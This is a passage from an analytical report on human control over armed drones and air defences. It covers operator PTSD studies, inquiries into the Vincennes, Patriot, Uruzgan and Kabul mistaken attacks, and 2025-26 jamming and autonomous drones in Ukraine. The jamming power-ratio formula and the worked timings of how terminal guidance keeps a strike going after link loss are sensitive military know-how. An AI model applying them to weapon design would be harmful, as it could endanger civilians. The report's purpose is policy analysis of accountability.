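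These accounts also depend on who agrees to talk and who arranges access to them. Linebaugh and Brandon Bryant, a former Predator operator who made his diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder public, spoke out after leaving. Former operators with nothing painful to report have less reason to contact a newspaper. Lee reached a much wider group, including critics within it, but he needed the Ministry of Defence's approval. Serving crew may be careful about what they tell a visitor their squadron has let in, and people who quit in distress may not want to be interviewed. Lee's interviews with partners help, since a husband or wife may notice changes that the operator would not mention.

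### What the health studies counted

US Air Force health studies cover more people than interviews do. *Drone Personnel* collects the main results, including those from two surveys led by Wayne Chappelle, in 2012 and 2014, and a study by Otto and Webber. All three looked for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms last more than a month and include intrusive memories of a traumatic event, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness.

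| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and McDonald, 2012 | 670 drone pilots and 751 pilots of crewed aircraft | Symptoms that indicate a high risk of PTSD | 5% of drone pilots, 1% of the others |
| Otto and Webber, 2013 | 709 drone pilots, compared with pilots of crewed aircraft | Mental health diagnoses or counselling, 2003 to 2011 | 1 in 12 drone pilots had at least one; no significant difference in diagnosis rates between the groups |
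| Chappelle and colleagues, 2014 | 1,084 drone operators | Clinically significant PTSD symptoms | 4.3% |

The first two results count different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A pilot who has nightmares but never sees a doctor could appear in the 2012 survey but would be missing from Otto and Webber's count. Pilots have reason to avoid doctors, because a diagnosis can block a promotion or temporarily disqualify them from their work. They may also play down their symptoms in a survey, especially one run by military psychologists.

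A low response rate also makes survey results uncertain, even when the sample is large enough for the percentages to look precise. Suppose the Air Force invites 2,000 operators, half of them answer, and 4% of those report serious symptoms. If the others didn't answer because they avoid the subject, and 10% of them have serious symptoms, the true rate is 7%. If they were mostly healthy and uninterested in the survey, and only 1% have serious symptoms, the true rate is 2.5%.

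Comparisons with other groups also need care. The 4.3% rate in the 2014 survey was at the low end of the 4 to 18% range it gave for troops returning from the battlefield. Lee mentions a rate of 6.9% for British personnel who served on the ground in Afghanistan, and research that puts the lifetime rate among civilians at no more than 7%. Based on his interviews, he would not expect the Reaper force to differ much, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. A lifetime rate includes people who recovered years ago, so it can't be compared directly with a survey of current symptoms.

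These figures refute the claim that drone operators in general are too detached to suffer, but they are much less informative about the moral buffer. In the 2014 survey, almost 96% of operators did not report clinically significant symptoms. Some of them may have been detached, and others may have cared a great deal about the people they killed, believed the strikes were right and slept well. PTSD rates cannot distinguish between these groups, just as the absence of PTSD in an infantryman does not show that he found killing easy.

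### Killing or shift work

In the 2012 survey, 20% of drone personnel reported high emotional distress, a broader category that includes anxiety and depression. That is four times the share at high risk of PTSD. The surveys that *Drone Personnel* reviews all list long hours, shift work and changes of shift as contributors, which crews can experience without ever firing a weapon.

Nearly everyone complained to Lee that British crews seldom got even their nominal schedule of six days on and three off. Spouses and partners thought someone could do the job for two and a half to three years without a long break. One husband said his wife nearly collapsed in tears when she came home after an intense period, which he put down partly to exhaustion and partly to that day's operation.

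The two causes are hard to separate because preparing to kill is itself tiring. Most of Lee's interviewees described a surge of adrenaline before a strike, which for most began as soon as they started the process. Yet a pilot might fire only once for every five or six times the process began. One crew member found the cancelled strikes harder, because the tension had no release and the enemy remained free to kill somebody. Counting only missiles fired would therefore miss much of this strain. Crews also knew that commanders and intelligence staff were watching live, and that the squadron would show the video at its morning briefing.

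Simply comparing people who have killed with people who have not could therefore mislead. Suppose 80 people in a busy squadron of 100 have killed, and 20 in a quiet squadron of 100. Night shifts cause all the distress, which affects 30% of the busy squadron and 10% of the quiet one, regardless of who has killed. Across both squadrons, 26 of the 100 people who have killed are distressed, compared with 14 of the 100 who have not. The comparison would wrongly suggest that killing almost doubles the rate of distress.

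To avoid this error, researchers would have to compare people who work similar shifts but differ in whether they have killed. Jeangène Vilmer quotes a 2018 study in which Chappelle and colleagues concluded that responsibility for a death has emotional effects independent of the physical dangers of combat. This result is important for people who kill from a safe distance, but it doesn't separate the effects of killing from those of lack of sleep.

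### Moral injury

Some of what crews describe fits neither tiredness nor PTSD. *Moral injury* refers to lasting harm that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, and Lee warns that the term may become too broad to explain anything. He proposes three situations in which the term could apply to Reaper crews.

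One is watching an atrocity without being able to stop it. A sensor operator watched a prisoner's beheading within 18 hours of returning from a school camping trip. Another is acting, or seeing others act, against one's own moral standards. Jake, another sensor operator, told Lee that he hated having killed people and hated that he now seemed able to live with it. The third is causing harm by mistake. Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator, had joined the Reaper force to protect troops in Afghanistan. His first strike destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives but also killed several civilians. The crew had followed the approved procedures. They watched for hours as people removed the bodies.

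Both sides of the argument could cite Jake's remark. He was plainly engaged with what he was doing, but he became used to it over time. Moral engagement and disengagement can exist in the same person, who might answer an interviewer differently after one year of service than after five.

These accounts also show that crew members can feel responsible for events they could not control. A pilot whom Lee calls Johnny was guarding soldiers on a road when a bomb hidden under a puddle destroyed their vehicle. Neither the drone's camera nor the soldiers' detectors had revealed it. Johnny could not have prevented the explosion, but he kept feeling that he had failed to protect them. Someone behind a moral buffer would have the opposite problem, because they could stop an attack but would feel little responsibility for its result. How guilty crew members feel is therefore not a reliable guide to how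 much control they had, and researchers have looked for more direct measures of felt responsibility in the laboratory.

### FPV pilots and map supervisors

Ukraine's FPV pilots see the people they kill through goggles, but they work near enough to the front for enemy artillery and drones to reach them. If a pilot develops PTSD, the cause might be a death seen through the goggles, a shell that hit the shelter or the loss of a friend. Researchers cannot use the Air Force studies to estimate the effect of the goggles alone, because the crews in those studies mostly worked far from that danger.

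The FPV pilot may also see a face more clearly than a Reaper crew does, so in Jeangène Vilmer's terms the perceptual distance is very short. But the epistemic distance is long, because the pilot may have known of this person for only a few minutes. The pilot's picture cuts out on impact, while the operator of the spotter drone watches the wounded man afterwards. If Lee's crews are right that the aftermath stays with them, that operator may be more affected than the pilot. Terminal guidance could widen the difference if the pilot loses the picture before the drone arrives.

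A supervisor watching ten drones on a map lacks the close view and weeks of observation that Reaper crews have. Empathic bridging takes time and detail, and this supervisor may have only ten seconds and a red symbol. The moral-buffer argument is most plausible in this case, and Reaper crews' testimony is least useful for answering it. None of these interviews or surveys compared people doing the same job with different displays, such as live video and map symbols, so it is unclear how much of a Reaper crew's sense of closeness comes from the picture and how much from the time they spend on each target, the people they work with, or the kind of person who stays in the job.

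## What official inquiries found after mistaken attacks

Official inquiries start from a known mistake and work backwards through recordings, messages and interviews. Two of the four cases below involve air defence crews, who did not fly drones but had to judge distant aircraft from what they saw on screens. The other two involve US drone operations in Afghanistan.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

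On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, connected a radar to computers, displays and missiles. It recorded the radar data and most of the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's memories for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

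The sensors worked well and tracked the airliner from take-off at Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The plane climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and stayed inside a 20-mile-wide civil air corridor. Its transponder, which answers radio queries with an identifying code, sent only a type of code that both civil and military aircraft use.

The displays made this harder to see. The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, the crew had to watch the numbers change on a small console readout. A separate device displayed transponder replies, but only from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust to follow a moving aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not adjust the device for almost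 90 seconds. During that time the device picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Another crew member then labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens.

Most of the team accepted the label. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser could see the same figures but passed on the report without checking them. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

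Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system, which is almost the opposite of automation bias. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others mistook it for altitude.

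The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. The captain of the *Vincennes* had a harder decision because the airliner was flying towards his ship.

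Humans were in the loop when the *Vincennes* fired. Captain Will Rogers turned a firing key, and other operators had to authorise the launch from their consoles. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request radar guidance for the missiles while an inexperienced officer struggled to complete the authorisation. These steps slowed the launch but did not make anyone re-examine the target. Rogers also used "command by negation", which meant his subordinates acted unless he objected. He personally approved the launch, but his role in identifying the target was closer to on-the-loop control.

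Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. The regional commander had agreed to the attack if the aircraft ignored warnings, but had no live data to check the identification. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot probably was not listening to the civil distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

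The regional command made matters worse by instructing ships to treat every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until they had identified it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 label made little difference because, under these instructions, the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft the same way. If he was right, correcting the label would not have been enough, and somebody would also have had to prove within minutes that the aircraft was civilian.

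Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct. Only one officer received a censure, an administrative letter from Crist. Crowe objected that such a letter was meant to be a private lesson and could not stay private after so much publicity. According to the U.S. Department of Defense file, the defence secretary then told Crist to withdraw it.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can fire in two modes, which CNAS (2017) calls semi-automatic and automatic. In semi-automatic mode an operator approves each launch, while in automatic mode the system can launch without approval. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had the job of stopping ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The batteries shot down two allied aircraft by mistake, probably while operating in different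 modes.

A Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait late on 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. According to the RAF board of inquiry's findings, given in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's radar tracked the Tornado as it began its descent, and the battery's transponder query got no reply. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world and were too broad for the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, believed the classification and fired in self-defence.

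The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board described them as launching the missile, which points to a human in the loop. The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it meant that the battery was working without its normal links to battalion headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked one set of identification codes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have warned the aircrew of the failure.

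According to the board, the crew would probably have seen the Tornado reclassified if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change. They could have stopped the attack by withholding approval, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he returned to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, indicated that a Patriot had mistaken one of the two aircraft, which must have been White's F/A-18, for a ballistic missile. Its public summary does not give the firing mode. Soon after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quoted an expert who suspected that the automatic mode was involved and expected investigators to examine it.

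Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, later gave a fuller account in his book *Army of None*. The system was in automatic mode, but the crew had kept the launchers on standby so it could not fire. When a false missile track appeared, a superior told them to make the launchers ready, and the system fired. On this account, the crew were on the loop, and the standby setting was their safeguard. The order to ready the launchers was meant to prepare for a possible attack, and nobody separately approved shooting at White's aircraft. The public summary doesn't establish how many seconds the crew then had to intervene.

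The Defense Science Board criticised the Patriot's "largely automatic" operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles during a campaign in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on one mission in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. The two mistaken shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

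The Board wanted operators to have more control, better displays and better training. The Tornado case shows why approval alone would not have been enough. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft.

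US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In its summary, the Defense Science Board blames no individual for either shootdown and mentions no punishment.

### The Uruzgan convoy, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* recounts that everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. A Predator crew in Nevada had been watching the vehicles for more than three hours.

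US special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the nearby village of Khod, and commanders believed the convoy was bringing fighters to attack them. The special forces had reason to fear being outnumbered. *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) notes that Human Rights Watch had warned 18 months earlier that such small, lightly armed teams often needed rapid support, which increased the risk to civilians.

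The Predator's camera recorded people and vehicles, first in the dark and then in daylight, but many details were unclear. Analysts in Florida watched the video and typed their observations into a chat window. The crew in Nevada read the messages, discussed the video among themselves and described it by radio to the special forces, who could not see it. The officer deciding whether to attack therefore heard a summary that depended partly on the analysts' interpretations of unclear video.

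The US military later released a transcript of the crew's conversation. It shows how uncertain observations became evidence of a threat:

| What the crew or analysts noticed | How they discussed it | Effect on the identification |
|---|---|---|
| A possible object beside a man | The sensor operator thought it might be only a warm patch; the pilot had hoped to make out a rifle | The search for weapons continued |
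| No clear weapons on several men | A crew member suggested that they were hiding weapons under their clothes | The lack of visible weapons became suspicious |
| A possible child near a vehicle | Analysts reported a child in the chat; the crew doubted it and complained that analysts were quicker to report children than rifles | The child became an "adolescent" who might be a fighter |
| Men praying | The crew took this as preparation for an attack | An ordinary act counted as hostile |
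| About 20 men | The crew called them "military-aged males" on the radio | A description of age and sex came to suggest fighters |

The crew resolved each doubt in favor of seeing the convoy as hostile, and the radio messages left out much of the uncertainty. No one had to invent an observation for this to happen. Intercepted radio calls for Taliban fighters to gather made the interpretation more plausible, although nothing tied the calls to these vehicles. By the time of the attack, the convoy was driving away from Khod.

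Humans were in the loop throughout, and no software selected the target. The special forces commander on the ground ordered the attack, and helicopter crews carried it out. The Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians* reported that the crews noticed only after their first salvo that some people wore brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, and then stopped firing. The helicopter crews saw directly what the Predator crew had not picked up from hours of video.

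Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says he found that the crew ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. McHale also blamed two command posts, which should have helped the ground commander weigh the evidence. The command posts then waited about 12 hours to report likely civilian deaths, even though, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

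Four officers received career-damaging reprimands and two junior officers letters of admonishment, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths*. These were administrative penalties, not criminal convictions. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew separately.

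### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US Reaper fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One of the adults was the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and US forces expected another attack.

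Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented his main findings that November but kept the full report classified. In 2023 the *New York Times* published details from an earlier Central Command investigation, which it had obtained in part through a lawsuit.

Drones watched the car for about eight hours as Ahmadi went about an ordinary working day, giving colleagues lifts and loading containers of water. The video was clear enough to follow his movements but not to show what he was carrying. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Analysts inferred from a package's size and careful handling that it contained explosives. They also took the car's erratic route as a sign that the driver was trying to avoid surveillance.

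The people directing the strike came to believe that the car was an imminent threat to the airport. When it stopped in the courtyard, they could hit it away from busy streets. Said found that the video showed a child there about two minutes before the launch. He thought that a viewer could easily miss the child in real time, though someone who knew where to look could see the child.

This attack also had humans in the loop. A commander in the strike cell, the team running the operation, approved it, and the Reaper's crew fired. They had eight hours to study the car but only minutes to check the courtyard for people. The long surveillance may even have weakened the final check, because by then the team had collected many apparent reasons to suspect Ahmadi.

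Said blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. He found no violation of the law of war. His recommendations included having a person or group in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view. General Kenneth McKenzie, head of Central Command, publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. In December, the defence secretary accepted senior commanders' advice that nobody be punished.

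### Where control failed

Human approval failed in at least four of the five attacks, while the F/A-18 case was probably a failure of supervision. The table leaves entries open where the public findings do not settle them.

| Attack | Human role | Time to judge | Available evidence against attacking | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Approval | Less than 4 minutes | Rising altitude on the consoles; an officer's warning | One censure, withdrawn |
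| Tornado | Approval, on the board's account | About 1 minute | None clear to the crew; waiting would probably have helped | None reported |
| F/A-18 | Probably supervision | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| Uruzgan convoy | Approval | More than 3 hours | Analysts' report of a child; no clear weapons | Four reprimands, two admonishments |
| Kabul car | Approval | About 8 hours | A child briefly visible on video; no confirmed explosives | None |

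More time would probably have saved the Tornado, and might have let someone on the *Vincennes* read the altitude. But in Uruzgan and Kabul, people had hours and used them to build a stronger case for a mistaken belief. The earlier calculation of how many targets an operator can check in ten seconds therefore covers only part of the problem. An operator also needs evidence that could show the target is wrong, and a reason to look for it.

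Adding people doesn't necessarily add checks, and a large team can give a commander more confidence than the evidence justifies. Suppose four people each have a 10% chance of misidentifying a target. The chance that all four are wrong is one in 10,000 if they judge independently, but one in ten if three of them repeat the fourth's opinion. On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the claim that the airliner was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

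The *Vincennes* killed more than ten times as many people as the helicopters in Uruzgan, yet only the Uruzgan investigation led to lasting reprimands. One reason is that Fogarty judged Rogers by the information Rogers had received, which made his decision seem reasonable. The people who gave him false information had made honest mistakes under stress. Judging each person this way can clear everyone even when the team performed badly. In the Uruzgan case, McHale instead found that the Predator crew and the command posts had handled information unprofessionally, which gave commanders individual failings to punish.

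Politics may also have influenced the reprimands. According to the Review-Journal, the US released McHale's report as part of an effort to calm Afghan anger over civilian deaths. The reprimands are therefore a poor measure of how much control each officer had, though they may still have been deserved.

### Limits of the inquiries

Inquiries like these examine attacks that went wrong, so they cannot show how often each arrangement fails. Suppose a force makes 1,000 attacks that need human approval and 20 that proceed unless a person intervenes. Four of the approved attacks and one of the supervised attacks hit the wrong target. Four of the five inquiries would then concern approved attacks, although the error rate is only 0.4% with approval, compared with 5% with supervision. To compare the two fairly, investigators would also need to count correct attacks and the times a crew rightly held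 fire, as the crew of the *Sides* did.

Some mistaken attacks are never officially investigated. A few days after the Kabul strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The military changed its account after journalists visited the house, interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and traced his movements. This was possible in a capital city full of reporters, but a similar mistake in a remote valley might have stayed in the records as a successful attack on a car bomb.

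Hindsight affects how investigators judge the cases they examine. Once they know that an aircraft was an airliner, its steady climb stands out from dozens of less useful facts. A child whom a viewer missed in live video is hard to overlook when someone replays the footage and points to the right place. Investigators can correct for this by asking what people could reasonably have noticed at the time, but if they go too far, they may accept a crew's expectations as an excuse for not checking them.

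Memory is unreliable too. Several people on the *Vincennes* remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet around the time of the attack. Fogarty traced one such memory to the falling wreckage, which passed that height 33 seconds after a missile hit. Without the tapes, their shared memory might have seemed strong evidence that the airliner had dived. But investigators could not recover the console actions that mattered most from the tapes, those of the captain, his air-warfare adviser and his tactical officer.

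Armed forces also have an interest in how inquiries into their own conduct turn out. Soon after the shootdown, Crowe told the press that the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty contradicted him on both points. Crowe then reviewed Fogarty's findings and argued that Iran bore the main responsibility. Fogarty was willing to correct a superior, but that superior still helped decide whether anyone would be disciplined.

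The Tornado shootdown is a rare case in which two countries investigated the same incident and shared their evidence. Central Command's public account emphasised the failed transponder on the British aircraft. The RAF board accepted this failure, but also listed the Patriot's classification criteria, rules, training and missing communications. Each country focused more on the other's failings, although the RAF also criticised its own equipment and instructions.

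Even an independent inquiry can be too narrow if it considers only whether an attack was lawful. In *Compliance trap*, Holder (2022) uses Uruzgan to challenge the assumption that protecting civilians mainly means reducing violations of the law, and that harm from a lawful attack is therefore acceptable. Said found no legal violation in the Kabul strike, yet his recommendations implied that a better procedure might have saved ten people. If he had considered only legality, he would have missed the changes most likely to prevent another such strike.

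## How armed drones are controlled in war in 2025 and 2026

The US drones over Uruzgan and Kabul had working satellite links, so their crews could watch for hours and call off an attack until the last moments. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals, so a pilot's ability to choose a target or call off an attack often depends on whether the signal gets through.

### Why the link decides who controls the drone

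A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses. It doesn't need to be very powerful, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance and the jammer is usually much closer to the drone than the pilot is:

**Jammer's advantage at the drone = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²**

An attack drone might be 10 kilometres from its pilot, who transmits at 1 watt, and 1 kilometre from a jammer beside the target, which transmits at 10 watts. Over open ground and with similar antennas, the jammer's signal would reach the drone 1,000 times stronger than the pilot's. A relay drone 2 kilometres from the attack drone, also transmitting at 1 watt, would cut the jammer's advantage to 40 times. Radios that hop between frequencies reduce it further, because the jammer has to spread its power across more frequencies.

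The drone sends video the other way, to a receiver near the pilot. If the jammer is 11 kilometres from that receiver, the jammer's signal there is only about eight times as strong as the drone's, and hills may block it. A pilot can therefore lose control of the drone but still see the road, and may see a child walk up to the truck without being able to turn the drone away.

Fibre-optic cable solves this problem, so the pilot can normally steer until impact. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reports that Russian developers are fitting fibre to cheaper drones. They have also reportedly built fibre-optic drones that relay signals to other drones, extending their range to up to 60 kilometres. But if the relay uses radio for the last part of the route, an enemy can still jam that part.

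The other solution is to do without a link. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone shaped like a small aeroplane and built mostly of plywood, normally needs a pilot and a radio link. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026), a newer version carries only a camera and a computer, and the computer navigates, searches for a target and controls the final dive. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, said that Russia was also testing a fibre-optic Molniya.

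Jamming affects neither of these versions, but people have much less control over the autonomous one. They cannot call off its attack after launch, while the pilot of a fibre-optic Molniya can do so until about a second before impact. From the ground the two may look almost the same, and neither gives off the radio signals that would warn people nearby.

### From target lock to impact

Most wartime use of AI in attack drones is for terminal guidance, which falls between these extremes. Once the pilot has placed a box around the target, the software stores the image inside it, looks for the closest match in each new frame and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. In Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the last 500 metres.

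A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. In the example below, a jammer cuts the link after 8 seconds, and the pilot needs about a second to notice a change and react.

| Time after lock | Distance to the truck | What happens | Can the pilot stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 500 metres | The pilot marks the truck and the software takes over the steering | Yes |
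| 7 seconds | 325 metres | Last moment at which the pilot can notice something new and respond | Just |
| 8 seconds | 300 metres | The link fails | No |
| 20 seconds | 0 | The drone hits the truck | No |

The pilot can no longer stop the attack once the link fails, 12 seconds before the drone hits. In that time, a bystander could walk about 17 metres, far enough to reach the truck from the other side of the road. If the link failed one second after the lock, the pilot would have almost no time to reconsider. A designer could make the drone break off whenever it lost the signal, but armies fit terminal guidance largely so that the drone can continue its attack without one.

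A drone without terminal guidance will usually miss if jamming cuts its link to the pilot. The jamming therefore protects whatever the drone was about to hit, including a civilian vehicle that the pilot had mistaken for a military one. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue to its target without the link, which makes it more effective against military targets but also removes this accidental protection for civilians.

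The software can also switch to something the pilot did not choose. A simple tracker follows a patch of light and dark without identifying what it shows. If the truck passes behind a tree as a similar vehicle comes the other way, the tracker may follow the wrong one. More capable software might detect the mistake, but it also has more scope to select targets itself.

Manufacturers and journalists often use "AI" both for video trackers, which need somebody to mark the target first, and for programs that recognise vehicles, which could be set to choose a target. In October 2025, StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) described the Molniya drone's equipment as a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Beskrestnov was saying Molniyas carried YOLOv5, a widely available program that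 finds and classifies objects in a picture.

Recognition software can also leave the choice to the pilot. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Мартищенко quotes a Ukrainian who praised AI that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, even when the pilot might not see it. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would take 40 seconds to cover that distance, which gives the pilot time to check. But the pilot starts with the software's suggestion and a distant speck, and in the automation-bias experiments people often deferred to a machine even after making up their own minds.

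In November 2025, a Ukrainian FPV drone used terminal guidance to strike a vehicle after the link to its operator failed. The operator had already selected the target, so a human was in the loop for that decision but could not call off the strike once the link was lost. McAuliffe describes the vehicle only as a "probable" Russian tank.

### Spiderweb and the pilot with five bombers

Ukraine relied on similar guidance in a far larger attack. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, it launched drones from trucks that it had smuggled close to airfields deep inside Russia. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the drones hit up to 41 aircraft. That figure comes from Ukraine, which had reason to present the raid as a success, and it doesn't show how many drones lost their signal or how many of those still hit an aircraft.

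Accounts of the software's role also differ. Business Insider, in a story excerpted by the Institute for the Study of War, reported Ukraine's claim that the drones used AI to "find and strike" their targets when they lost signal. According to Just Security's analysis, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If an operator had marked one bomber before the signal failed, the software only finished the attack, but if the operator had marked a row of bombers, the software may have picked one.

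The difference may not matter much on a military airfield, where parked bombers are large, distinctive and unlikely to move, and few civilians are near them. The same software would be much more dangerous on a street where an army lorry had stopped between two delivery vans.

A shortage of people is another reason to automate. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has had one operator control a whole raid to save manpower. The limit in the earlier fan-out example was also five, but bombers need different amounts of attention at different times, perhaps little on the way to the target and a great deal over it.

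The timing of the raid therefore affects how much control the operator has. If the bombers reach their targets one minute apart, the operator can spend a minute on each. If all five arrive within the same minute, the operator has 12 seconds for each, unless some of the bombers can circle and wait. A unit that wants surprise will prefer to have them arrive together, which leaves the operator less time to check each target.

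### Defences and weapons that wait for approval

Drones that shoot down other drones raise fewer concerns because their targets carry no crew. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that interceptors were autonomously hitting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. According to NV, the operator sees the targets moving on a display, selects one and orders the interceptor to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, recognises it and homes in. This is human-in-the-loop control with terminal guidance, although Fedorov described the strikes as autonomous.

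Human approval works here because ordinary Shaheds are slow, but that may change. According to Новини.LIVE's *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі*, earlier jet-powered versions flew at about 280 to 300 kilometres an hour, while the Geran-5 can reach 1,000 when manoeuvring. A crew that detects a drone 10 kilometres away has two minutes to stop it if it flies at 300 kilometres an hour, and 36 seconds if it flies at 1,000. The interceptor needs much of that time to climb and catch up.

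Large raids also give crews less time for each decision. Russia launched more than 350 drones and 68 missiles at Ukraine in the night before 6 July 2026, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. If 50 drones crossed one crew's sector in ten minutes, the crew would have an average of 12 seconds for each.

Older defences, such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot, have a supervised automatic mode for this situation. People set the criteria for firing, such as speed and course, in advance instead of deciding on each target. This is easier to justify on a warship in open sea than over a city, where an automatic gun would also have to avoid the defenders' own interceptors. The crew must watch for friendly aircraft that meet the criteria by accident, as Lieutenant White's F/A-18 apparently did in 2003.

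Some attack drones could be operated with a human either in the loop or on the loop. Anduril has described its Altius both as having an operator on the loop and as having one who decides on each strike. Both descriptions could be true of the same aircraft if its software can select a target and a setting determines whether it must wait for approval. An army could then promise to keep a human in the loop but change the setting during a war, with no visible change to the drone. Jamming would add to the pressure to change it, because a drone that must wait for approval cannot attack if its link to the operator fails before approval arrives.

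### The V2U

Analysts most often cite Russia's V2U as having gone further towards autonomy. It appeared in early 2025, and that June Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of its parts. According to RBC-Ukraine, it used a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, to analyse images and select targets. It had a single satellite-navigation module and probably navigated by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

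The V2U also had a modem that could have let a pilot fly it remotely. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that the modem used a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which would have let the drone use the phone network over Ukraine. A drone built this way could choose its own target, follow a pilot's commands or switch between the two.

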